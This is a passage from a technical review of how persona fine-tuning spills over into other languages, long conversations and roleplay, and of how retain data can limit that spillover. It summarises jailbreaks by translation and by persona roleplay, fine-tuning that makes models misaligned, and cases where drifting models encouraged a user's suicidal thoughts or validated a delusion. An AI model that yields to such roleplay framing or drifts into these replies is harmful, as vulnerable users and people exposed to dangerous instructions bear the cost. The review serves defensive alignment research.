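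For the 70B model, the full set's advantage probably came more from its language coverage than from its size, although it was 12 times as large as the English set. The set of six common languages had six times as much data as the English set but lowered the rate in the rarer languages only from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the rarer languages doubled the data and lowered the rate to 0.8%.

The 8B results don't fit the paper's conclusion that English data is insufficient, because English-only training did better than training on all 12 languages. But English-only training also reduced the share of replies in the user's own language, which the safety score didn't measure. That share fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, even though Slovenian users were still fairly safe from harmful answers.

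Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data. After English training, 6.2% of its answers in Latvian were unsafe, slightly fewer than after training on Latvian itself. After Latvian training, 35.0% of its answers in English were unsafe. English would therefore be a reasonable choice if a developer could include retain data in only one language. However, these runs restored a behaviour the model had lost, which is harder than preserving an existing behaviour with a retain set.

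Refusal is also simpler than most of what makes up a persona. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) is closer in subject, but compares finished models. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M were about as sycophantic in the low-resource languages covered by their alignment data as in high-resource ones, but much more sycophantic in languages absent from that data. The paper attributes the difference to training coverage. That is plausible, but the uncovered languages are probably also rare in pretraining data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

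### English retain sets in unlearning

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied the language of a retain set in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*. They taught Qwen2-7B facts about 40 invented people in five languages, then trained it to forget some of the facts while retaining the others. When both the forget and the retain questions were in English, the model then answered almost everything in Chinese. Its replies averaged 79.1 on a scale where 100 means a reply is entirely in the wrong language. With both sets in all five languages, the average was 0.4. Llama-3.1-8B went from 21.8 to 0.5 in the same comparison, and it mostly failed by answering English questions in Spanish.

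The multilingual retain data may not explain this improvement, because the forget data changed at the same time. The English retain set also failed in English, where Qwen2 gave none of the retained answers word for word, with or without the retain term. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the training penalizes English answers, so the model gives the same answers in another language. The facts survived, since a judge that ignored the language of the replies accepted 90% to 94% of the retained answers. A persona edit that only imitates good examples has no such penalty, so it is less likely to cause this failure.

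*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that after unlearning in one language, models sometimes lost knowledge they should have kept in that language, but the changes to such knowledge in other languages were generally small and showed no pattern. The intended forgetting spread much further across languages. Facts unrelated to an edit may therefore need less protection in other languages than the edited trait does, though tone and values may not behave like facts.

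### The reference model in the same language

A model's behavior can differ between languages before any edit. Work from 2023 and 2024 found that translating a harmful request into a rarer language often makes a model comply, but the gap can go either way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) translated 200 harmful requests into 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the English originals, but 13.7% of its answers to the translations were unsafe. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation.

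Spillover must therefore be judged against the reference model's behaviour on the same prompts in the same language. In the table of harmless fine-tuning above, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 25.8% of Portuguese requests after training in Portuguese. That is nearly double the original model's 13.2% in Portuguese, but comparing it with the original's 34.5% in English would hide the increase. Internal measurements also need same-language baselines. Yoo and colleagues found that a safety threshold calibrated on English would have triggered intervention on the model's default state in all 30 other languages.

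Norms of directness and warmth also support this standard. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared the interpersonal advice models generated in a language with the advice they gave when prompted with a persona based on that language. The persona prompts produced more confrontation and less redirection in all 12 translated languages. So asking a model to imitate a Japanese speaker is a poor substitute for having the reference model answer in Japanese.

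A same-language reference measures how much fine-tuning changes a model's responses, but not whether those responses are good. On Krasnodębska and colleagues' set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 34.6% in Latvian and 0.6% in English before its refusals were removed. A retain set of the model's own Latvian responses would help preserve that weakness, just as a retain set of its own responses on agentic tasks would preserve bad behaviour there.

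Translated prompts can also contain errors. In *HealMed* (2026), replacing machine-translated medical questions with expert-reviewed versions shifted scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. Native speakers who checked Hawkins and colleagues' training data judged 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Giving both models the same prompts cancels some of this error, but not if the translation removes the feature being tested, for example by turning a hesitant question into a blunt one.

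Automated judges add their own errors. Native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels in Neuwinger and colleagues' dataset but only 65% of the benign ones. Suppose a judge labels a reply as direct with probability $a$ if it is direct and $b$ if it is not. If the true share of direct replies is $q_0$ before the edit and $q_1$ after it, the measured shares are $m_0$ and $m_1$, and

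$$m_1 - m_0 = (a-b)(q_1 - q_0)$$

The subtraction removes the effect of a judge's constant tendency to call replies direct, provided the judge errs equally often on both models. It does not correct for a judge that distinguishes poorly between direct and indirect replies. A true rise of 30 points is measured as 24 when $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, but as 12 when $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$.

### A directness edit in English and Hindi

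Suppose a developer uses English examples to train a model to state its judgement in the first sentence and drop needless hedges. When a user asks about leaving a job without savings, the edited model replies "Don't leave this job yet", whereas the reference model lists considerations on both sides. The retain prompts are all in English.

Hindi has a polite word for "you", *aap*, and a familiar one, *tum*. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that the choice marks respect and social distance, and that a system loses this information if it treats both words as a generic "you". The new advice could be *Aap abhi yah naukri mat chhoriye* or *Tum abhi yah naukri mat chhoro*. Both say "Don't quit this job now" equally directly, but the familiar form may offend a stranger. The edit might change the form of address along with the hedging, since hedging and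 *aap* are both ways of being polite.

The developer prepares 200 requests for advice in each language and gives them to both models. Native speakers write the Hindi requests, using *aap* throughout. The numbers below are invented. The judge has the same error rates as in the previous example, with the higher ones applying to Hindi.

| Measure | Reference model | Edited model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
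| English, judged direct | 42% | 74% | +32 |
| Hindi, judged direct | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Hindi, polite address | 98% | 71% | −27 |

Native speakers label a sample of replies from both models, and the developer uses the labels to estimate $a$ and $b$. Dividing the measured changes by $a-b$ gives increases of 40 points in English and 30 in Hindi. Most of the directness therefore transferred, although the uncorrected changes made it seem that the edit had hardly reached Hindi. The true share of direct replies in Hindi rose from 25% to 55%. This would look like a failure next to the edited model's true English share of 80%, but Hindi speakers may well prefer it.

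The fall in polite address is spillover, and a program can detect most of it from pronouns and verb endings. The judge needs to read the replies in their original language, because English translation would turn both the polite and familiar forms into "you" and hide the problem. Hawkins and colleagues translated replies back into English before judging them, which is reasonable when the only question is whether a model complied.

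More English retain prompts would not penalize the switch directly, because English does not distinguish between a polite and a familiar "you". The developer could add Hindi prompts where directness hardly matters, such as questions about train tickets, and keep the reference model's polite replies. For requests for advice, the reference model's replies would also preserve the old hedging, so the developer needs new Hindi examples that are direct and use *aap*. To test whether the Hindi retain prompts help, the developer can train one version with English retain prompts and another with some of them replaced by Hindi ones. Keeping the total number the same avoids the size confound that the refusal experiments had. Testing both versions in a held-out language, such as Polish, would show whether the protection spreads.

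## Long conversations and roleplay

A retain set made of single short exchanges constrains a model most directly at the start of a conversation. Later prompts include the model's own earlier replies, so an affectionate phrase in one of them can lead to a conversation unlike any prompt in the retain set.

How much this matters depends on whether one slip makes later slips more likely. Say that a reply slips if it shows the new persona where the developer did not want it. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a slip when no earlier reply has slipped, and $\beta$ the probability when at least one has. The first $n-1$ replies are all free of slips with probability $(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so reply $n$ slips with probability

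$$c_n = \beta - (\beta-\alpha)(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ below are only illustrative.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | First reply | Tenth reply | Thirtieth reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| 2% | 10% | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Single exchanges in the retain set limit $\alpha$ directly, but they limit $\beta$ only through shared parameters. A developer who tested only first replies would prefer the model in the second row to the one in the third, even though the second-row model slips about twice as often by the thirtieth reply.

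*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that slips accumulate. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to play fictional characters and scored how well it stayed in character as conversations grew from 10 to 60 turns. After ordinary fine-tuning on prepared dialogues, the score fell from 82 to 60. After training on dialogues of 20 and then 40 turns that the model had generated itself, it fell only from 88.2 to 83.0. Xu and colleagues think the model learned to recover from small slips. But training on the model's own dialogues can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning also trains on a model's own replies, and the score still fell from 86 to 74 with that method.

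The formula leaves out recovery, but models sometimes recover. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B gradually broke its word limits as conflicting instructions accumulated, but complied again as soon as a reminder restated the limits.

### Which conversations move a model away from its usual character

Models also drift without any persona edit. To measure this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates its usual assistant character from other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts per role, and the researchers used a judge model to discard answers that did not take on the role. They then calculated the assistant axis by subtracting the average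 activations across roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. Yoo and colleagues compared this same measure across languages.

Pushing activations along the axis changes behaviour, so the axis does more than correlate with it. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When its activations were pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

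Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. All three models stayed within the assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. They moved most when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed them to describe their own experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them within their usual range. A retain set of mainly tasks and factual questions would therefore sample the conversations in which the character is already most stable.

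Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position on the axis depends more on the latest user message than on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The inference is indirect, because neither regression included the model's previous position. If it holds, retaining single messages of the kinds that cause drift would cover part of the gap without any long conversations. However, Lu and colleagues also note that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. A retain set of isolated messages would miss this.

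Drift can be harmful. In one simulated conversation about AI consciousness, the user mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues studied this more systematically by giving the models a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role also mattered, since angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant but demon led to more harmful answers.

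To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which changes activations while the model is running:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The formula raises the component of $h$ along the axis to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise changes nothing. With $\tau$ near the assistant's typical value, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, those jailbreaks succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts across the three models, so many harmful answers remained. The researchers also chose the best setting partly by its results on these same tests, so the 60% figure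 is somewhat optimistic.

None of the four benchmarks tests roleplay. In one case study, Qwen played an information broker who facilitates insider trading. The capped model still took the role, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. This behaviour is desirable against a jailbreak but would be a flaw in an ordinary crime story.

These results mainly provide a baseline for a persona edit. Since unedited models drift in emotional conversations, a developer needs to run the same conversations with the edited and unedited models, compare them turn by turn, and count only the extra movement as spillover. Retaining the reference model's own replies from late in such a conversation could also preserve its drift, including replies as bad as Qwen's.

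### What tests of character training leave out

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for training personas intended to last, and tested how easily the trained personas break. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, remorseful, loving and deliberately misaligned ones.

Maiya and colleagues first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model answered prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization then trained the small model to favour the larger model's answers. Each of these examples was a single prompt and reply. In the last stage, the small model trained on 12,000 texts it had written, 10,000 of them reflections on its character and 2,000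 of them ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers chose ten turns because longer conversations were more likely to become too esoteric to understand.

To test the result, the researchers added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts and used a classifier to identify the persona from each reply. On average, the fully trained models kept their personas better than models given only a system prompt or steered through their activations.

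In some of these tests, keeping the persona is arguably a failure. One of the eight instructions asks for a neutral tone, and another tells the model to try very hard to respond neutrally, without any particular style. A user who sends either to a sarcastic assistant probably wants a plain answer, which the reference model would give. The test therefore does not distinguish resistance to attacks, which the developer wants, from failure to follow a reasonable style request, which would be spillover.

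In another test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) for recognizing the persona in that second reply.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchanges only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With reflections and self-conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

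A single earlier reply in the old style sometimes pulled the models trained only on single exchanges back towards that style. This is good evidence that persona depends on the conversation so far. The last stage added the reflections and more training overall as well as multi-turn data, so the result doesn't show that the multi-turn data fixed the problem. The test also stops at the second turn, so it can't show whether a character lasts through a long conversation.

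Maiya and colleagues checked much less of the behaviour that should have stayed unchanged. They ran five multiple-choice benchmarks on three of the personas and concluded that only the misaligned one reduced capability. But Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one, with a standard error of 1.2. Llama's score fell by 3 points with the flourishing persona, while Gemma's rose slightly with both. The benchmarks did not test written replies. Maiya and colleagues call this an initial check and suggest adding programming, creative writing and agentic tasks.

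The training included a KL penalty for stability, but the paper describes no separate retain set. Some training prompts came from a general instruction dataset, but the preferred answers to those prompts were also in the new persona. The paper also does not test whether a sarcastic model can still play a sincere character when a user asks for one.

### Spillover in roleplay

Spillover in roleplay is an unintended difference between how the edited model and the reference model play the same part, given the same instructions and conversation. It is a failure if an edit to the assistant's own character makes a villain kinder, crueller or blander, but the villain's lies and threats are not failures in themselves.

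*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) provides the closest measurement. Costa and Vicente had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. They repeated this with versions of the models fine-tuned on insecure code and on secure code. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the extremes of the scale 19% of the time. That share rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, but also to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

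Repeated answers under the same persona also became less consistent. The consistency score, which is the inverse of the typical spread between repetitions, fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. The spread therefore grew roughly fourfold with insecure code and two-and-a-half-fold with secure code. After secure code, most answers that varied differed by only one point on the scale. None of the four model families showed a detectable loss on MMLU after insecure code, so a standard knowledge test would not have revealed the change.

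Harmless fine-tuning can therefore change how a model plays roles. However, the evidence comes from questionnaires rather than roleplayed scenes, and from fine-tuning on coding data rather than a persona edit. Costa and Vicente also pool all the personas when they measure the overall change. If an edit made villains kinder and saints harsher, the pooled distribution might barely change, so a developer needs to compare the models from before and after the edit role by role.

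### The gentle villain

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant to be warmer, and a user asks it to play a moneylender who refuses a widow more time. The reference model's moneylender says, "You had until Friday. The men are coming for the furniture." The edited model's moneylender says, "I know how hard this year has been. Let us find a way through it together." The edited model's reply keeps the setting and vocabulary, so a judge that checks only whether the model stayed in role might pass it.

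The edit could affect all characters equally, or it could pull each of them part of the way towards the new persona. If a judge rates a character's warmth at $x$ before the edit, the second possibility gives

$$x' = x + k(m - x)$$

where $m$ is the warmth of the new persona and $k$ is the strength of the pull. The table uses invented ratings out of 10, with $m = 9$ and $k = 0.4$.

| Character | Reference model | Edited model | Change |
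|---|---|---|---|
| Moneylender | 1.5 | 4.5 | +3.0 |
| Station clerk | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Kind grandfather | 8.0 | 8.4 | +0.4 |

A developer who tested only friendly characters would see almost no change, even though the difference between the moneylender and the grandfather has shrunk from 6.5 points to 3.9. The most informative roles to sample are those that differ most from the new persona, such as cold and manipulative characters for a warmth edit, or flatterers and diplomats for an edit towards bluntness.

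An edited model's villain roleplay has to be compared with the reference model's, because most models already play villains poorly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested current models on 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Average fidelity to the character fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced scheming with plain aggression. An edited model that scores 2.6 on villains may therefore have lost nothing in the edit. The paper's scenes would make a useful test set, since a developer can run them on the model before and after the edit.

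In-role prompts are also easier to retain than the distressed questions in the warmth study. The developer doesn't want a warmer moneylender, so the reference model's own lines are the right target. But if the user steps out of the scene to say that it has become upsetting, the edited model should reply warmly in its own voice. Some persona examples should show this change of voice within a roleplay, or the model may learn to drop the new persona in any fictional setting.

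### A role that weakens the model's own limits

Spillover can also have the opposite effect, where roleplay loosens the model's limits more than it did before the edit. For example, a user might ask the model to play a retired safecracker who tells stories, then ask the safecracker how to open a particular safe. The reference model would stay in character but leave out working instructions, while the edited model would include them because a warm storyteller wants to please the listener.

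Testing refusals only outside roleplay could miss an edit that weakens them during roleplay. Suppose the reference model gives usable instructions in response to 2% of plain requests and 10% of in-role requests, and the edited model does so for 3% and 25%. The role adds 8 percentage points for the reference model and 22 for the edited one, so the edit has increased the effect of the role by 14 points. The plain requests alone show a rise of one point. Measuring the change in the role's effect requires testing both models with and without the role.

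Training a model for roleplay often weakens its safety. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that models trained to play particular characters, including Stephen Hawking as well as the villain Gaston, refused fewer harmful requests. In *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), raising the share of villain dialogue in Llama-3-8B's training data from 0% to 50% steadily lowered the model's safety scores while its roleplay scores improved.

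If a retain set includes villains and the developer takes their dialogue from novels or another model, the edited model may learn to play villains better and refuse less. The reference model's own in-role responses are safer because they reflect both how it already plays villains and what it already refuses to do. The developer should also include some scenes in which the user asks for something harmful through the character and the reference model declines. Without these scenes, the retain penalty would never apply to a refusal in character.

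### Which retain data could cover these settings

A developer has several ways to extend a retain set beyond single exchanges.

| Retain data | Source of the earlier assistant turns | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single exchanges by the reference model | None | All later turns |
| Full conversations by the reference model | Reference model | What happens after the edited model slips |
| Conversations continued by the edited model and scored against the reference model | Edited model | Users and topics missing from the simulations |
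| In-role responses by the reference model | Reference model, or none | Roles and scenes missing from the sample |

No published study seems to have compared these options for a persona edit. Full conversations by the reference model are the simplest extension, because the developer can generate them once. They cover long contexts and late requests, but every earlier assistant turn is still in the old style. In the formula for slips, they help keep $\alpha$ low throughout a conversation but don't directly reduce $\beta$. Xu and colleagues found a steep decline after training on prepared dialogues, which is discouraging, though they were teaching roles rather than preserving behaviour.

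Conversations that the edited model continues itself address $\beta$ more directly. Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method and a recipe in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) both penalize divergence from the original model on replies that the model in training writes. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a related method caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs, but tested it on tasks such as coding. Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence on long conversations. They used a slowly updated copy of the model to score the model's own dialogues. The copy could see a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the model in training saw only a short summary. This copy changed during training, whereas a retain set needs a fixed reference model.

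Scoring against the reference model is less reliable in long conversations, because the reference model also adapts to the earlier turns. After ten affectionate replies, it may predict an affectionate eleventh, so the divergence would be small even though the edited model's persona has changed. Xu and colleagues excluded dialogues that had gone badly out of character, partly because the teacher's predictions become unreliable there. The recipe in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* instead gives the teacher a cleaner context than the student. A developer could do the same by showing the reference model the conversation with the edited model's slips rewritten, or could concentrate the penalty on the turns where the slips begin.

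A developer could avoid generating new text throughout training by running a trial edit, letting the edited model talk to simulated users for 20 turns, and having the reference model write the next reply at several points. The developer could then add these replies to an ordinary retain set. Nobody seems to have tested this on a persona edit, and the reference model could still imitate the edited model's slips from earlier in the conversation.

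The nearest test for in-role prompts comes from *PerMix-RLVR*, in which Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and measured how consistently it could still play a role. The table shows the model's scores on PersonaGym, a roleplay benchmark.

| Training | Role consistency |
|---|---|
| None | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary solutions | 2.53 |
| The same, with persona prompts added | 2.88 |
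| Persona prompts, with solutions rewritten in the persona's style | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 3.06 |
| The same, with persona prompts added | 3.41 |

Oh and colleagues recovered about half of what fine-tuning had lost by adding personas to the prompts, even though the solutions ignored them. Adding solutions in the right style more than recovered the rest. With reinforcement learning, roleplay declined slightly until the prompts contained personas, despite a KL penalty towards the original model. This fits the view that the setting needs to appear in the data, although the personas were added to the training problems rather than to a separate retain set.

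The scores above 3.19 also mean the training improved roleplay instead of preserving it. Another model, GPT-5-mini, had rewritten the solutions, so some of the gain from them may come from its acting style. A developer who wants characters to stay as they were should have the reference model write the in-role responses and count a large improvement as a change too.

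## Choosing retain examples that fine-tuning is likely to damage

Even after deciding which settings to cover, a developer usually has far more candidate examples than a training run can use. Random sampling fills much of the retain set with answers that fine-tuning would hardly have changed. Kaczér and colleagues instead choose examples that similar fine-tuning has already damaged. Several unlearning studies focus on examples close to what the training targets.

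### Ranking candidates by loss gap

Kaczér and colleagues designed their method for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface. These companies cannot know what data customers will upload, so they need protective examples that also work against unfamiliar data. Kaczér and colleagues tested the method on four training sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice.

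They start by making several misaligned models on purpose, fine-tuning copies of the original model on harmful data from other domains. To protect a run on insecure code, for example, they used copies trained on legal, medical and security advice. They take their candidates from the benign part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of requests with answers. For each question $q$ and stored answer $a$ of $T$ tokens, they compute the average loss per token under each model:

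$$L_\theta(q,a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

A high loss means that the model finds the answer unlikely. They average the losses of the misaligned models to get $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$, then compare this with the aligned model's loss $L_0$:

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_0}{L_0 + \varepsilon}$$

The misaligned models have moved furthest from the good answers of the candidates with the highest $s$. Averaging over several models reduces the influence of any one harmful domain. The small constant $\varepsilon$ matters for answers to which the aligned model assigns a probability close to 1, as the table shows. The table uses invented losses and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

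| Candidate answer | Aligned model | Three misaligned models | Their average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on earning extra money | 1.00 | 1.50, 1.30, 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| "Paris", for the capital of France | 0.02 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Explanation of photosynthesis | 0.90 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The advice on money has a gap of 0.40 and a score of 0.40/1.10, or 0.36. The misaligned models typically give each token of that answer about two-thirds of the probability the aligned model gives it. The other two answers each have a gap of only 0.03. Without $\varepsilon$, "Paris" would score 1.5 and rank first despite its small gap.

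Many of the top candidates were refusals, because misaligned models often comply where the aligned model declines. Training on these refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore drop any answer that has a word such as "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" in its first ten words. They then spread the best remaining examples evenly through the harmful data, usually adding 5% to its size, or about 270 examples to 5,400. They estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with three misaligned models takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

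The keyword filter would work poorly for a warmth edit. It would discard a reply that begins "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and leave almost no refusals in the retain set to protect the model's refusal behavior. Kaczér and colleagues themselves suggest that a language model would identify refusals more accurately.

If the aligned model had written the answers, the loss gap, like replay, would match KL anchoring on average. Ranking prompts by the gap would then put first those where an anchor had the most to correct. The answers in WildGuardMix came from elsewhere, so the gap also reflects how well each model predicts text in a style other than its own.

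### How selection compared with other defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared selection with several other defences. Two of these also mix benign data into training, one using random examples from WildGuardMix and the other using the original model's responses to random WildGuardMix prompts. A third adds a KL penalty on the fine-tuning inputs. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations only during training, so that the weights shift less toward that trait. Inoculation prompting has a similar aim but uses a system prompt with an instruction to be evil.

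The main test uses the same eight open-ended questions as the work on conditional misalignment, each in three formats, with the same threshold for a misaligned answer. Answers that the judge model scores below 50 for coherence count as incoherent. A second test uses 30 new questions from the training domain to measure whether the model learned the narrow harmful task. The researchers wanted this score to stay high, because most customers would have no use for a defence that blocks learning. In a persona edit, the equivalent test would measure whether the model learned the wanted change.

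The table averages the results over the four training sets, in per cent. The first three columns are for Qwen2.5-7B and the last is for Qwen2.5-32B. (In the row for the model's own responses, the paper's main comparison for the 7B model repeats its results for 20% added data. The table uses its results for 5%, as in the other two mixtures.)

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow task learned | Incoherent general answers | Broad misalignment, 32B |
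|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| Random benign examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| Examples selected by loss gap | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| The original model's own responses | 2.4 | 37.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| KL penalty on fine-tuning inputs | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 4.5 |

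On the 7B model, selected examples left less than half as much broad misalignment as random ones, and the model still learned the narrow task. Adding 5% selected data worked slightly better than adding 20% random data, which left 1.2% of answers misaligned. The difference in coherence was larger. With 20% added data, 29.6% of answers were incoherent when the examples were random and 12.8% when they were selected.

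On the 32B model, the advantage nearly disappeared with 5% added data. Selection did better than random mixing on code and medical advice but slightly worse on legal and security advice. With 20% added data, selection did help, averaging 0.8% misaligned answers compared with 1.6% for random mixing. Removing refusals was essential at this size. When they were left in, selection with 5% added data produced 11.3% misaligned answers, more than twice as many as random examples. Every figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

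The result for replaying the model's own responses may matter most for retain sets. On the 32B model, 1.8% of general answers were incoherent after replaying these responses, compared with 7.4% for random examples and 7.7% for selected ones, and broad misalignment was about the same. A persona edit would normally use the reference model's responses anyway. Kaczér and colleagues did not try ranking those responses by loss gap, which would be an obvious next step.

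The KL penalty and preventive steering reduced broad misalignment at least as well as selection on the 32B model, but they also weakened the narrow learning. A smaller KL coefficient did not solve this for legal advice. At 0.01, the model learned the task almost fully, but 23.5% of its general answers were misaligned. At 0.1, about 3% were misaligned, but the rate of narrow harmful answers fell from 22% to 9%. On insecure code, a coefficient of 0.03 reduced broad misalignment while preserving the narrow learning. The comparison is slightly unfair to both defences because the narrow task was itself harmful, and methods that reduce harmful behaviour will interfere with learning it.

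### Why the KL penalty blocked an arithmetic task

Kaczér and colleagues therefore also tested harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions whose operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed meanings, and selected examples made little difference. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 1% or lower on all three, but the penalty did no harm when the operators kept their normal meanings.

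The penalty applied to the same prompts on which the model had to change, and the original model is extremely confident about arithmetic. Suppose it gives "6" a probability of one in a million after "2 + 3 =", and the penalty measures how far the new model diverges from it. With the researchers' coefficient of 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the new model answers "6" about 69% of the time. It would then get five such tokens in a row right only about 15% of the time. The actual scores were even lower, so the penalty probably slowed learning as well.

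A task can be new without causing this conflict. The original model scored zero on questions about Faroese texts. Plain fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6%, fine-tuning with the KL penalty to 44.6%, and fine-tuning with preventive steering to 48.8%. The original model was probably unsure of these answers rather than confident in different ones. Preventive steering failed in a reinforcement-learning run on school mathematics. Without a defence, a 3B model improved from 66% to 91%. With steering at the strength used in the main comparison, it fell to 38%. Random benign data left the gain intact, and the KL penalty reduced it by three points.

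A persona edit probably falls between these two tasks. A model that usually opens with a neutral sentence could have opened in many other ways, so a warmer opening conflicts less with its predictions than a wrong sum does. An edit that reverses a firm habit, such as always declining to give an opinion, would conflict more. A KL anchor on separate retain prompts largely avoids the problem, but this study did not include one.

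### What the ranking cannot find

Retain examples can only come from the candidate pool. WildGuardMix consists mainly of single questions with single answers, so even a perfect ranking of it would yield no tool results, late turns of long conversations, or role-play in which a villain has to stay cruel. The pool needs to cover these settings before its examples are ranked.

The tests have the same limitation because they used general questions in short chats. Even when random examples are mixed in, misbehaviour can return if a prompt contains cues from the harmful data, and Kaczér and colleagues did not test whether selected examples prevent this. They showed that the ranking works across subjects, since examples chosen without any insecure-code model reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code from 4.0% to 0.3%. But random examples reduced it to 0.6%, so most of the protection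 did not depend on the ranking.

Comparing scores between settings is also risky because the formula divides the gap by the aligned model's loss, which is much lower for predictable text such as code or tool calls. The same gap therefore produces a higher score there than in a conversation, and a single ranked list could fill up with code. Ranking candidates within each setting would avoid this. Averaging over tokens can also hide a disagreement about one decisive word, as it can with a KL penalty.

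For a persona edit, the developer knows the training data in advance, so a short trial run of the edit could replace the misaligned models. But choosing examples is harder, because a large loss gap can mean either that the edit did damage or that it worked as intended. After a trial run for warmth, the reference model's replies to grieving users would probably rank near the top, even though the developer wants those replies to change. Kaczér and colleagues did not face this problem, because the good answers in their pool were good whatever the customer wanted. A developer would have to remove examples from settings where the tone should change, or write new replies for them.

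### Damage near the target of unlearning

Unlearning studies suggest choosing retain examples by how close they are to the target of the training, which doesn't require a trial run. Two inputs are usually considered close if they produce similar activations inside the model, often measured by cosine similarity.

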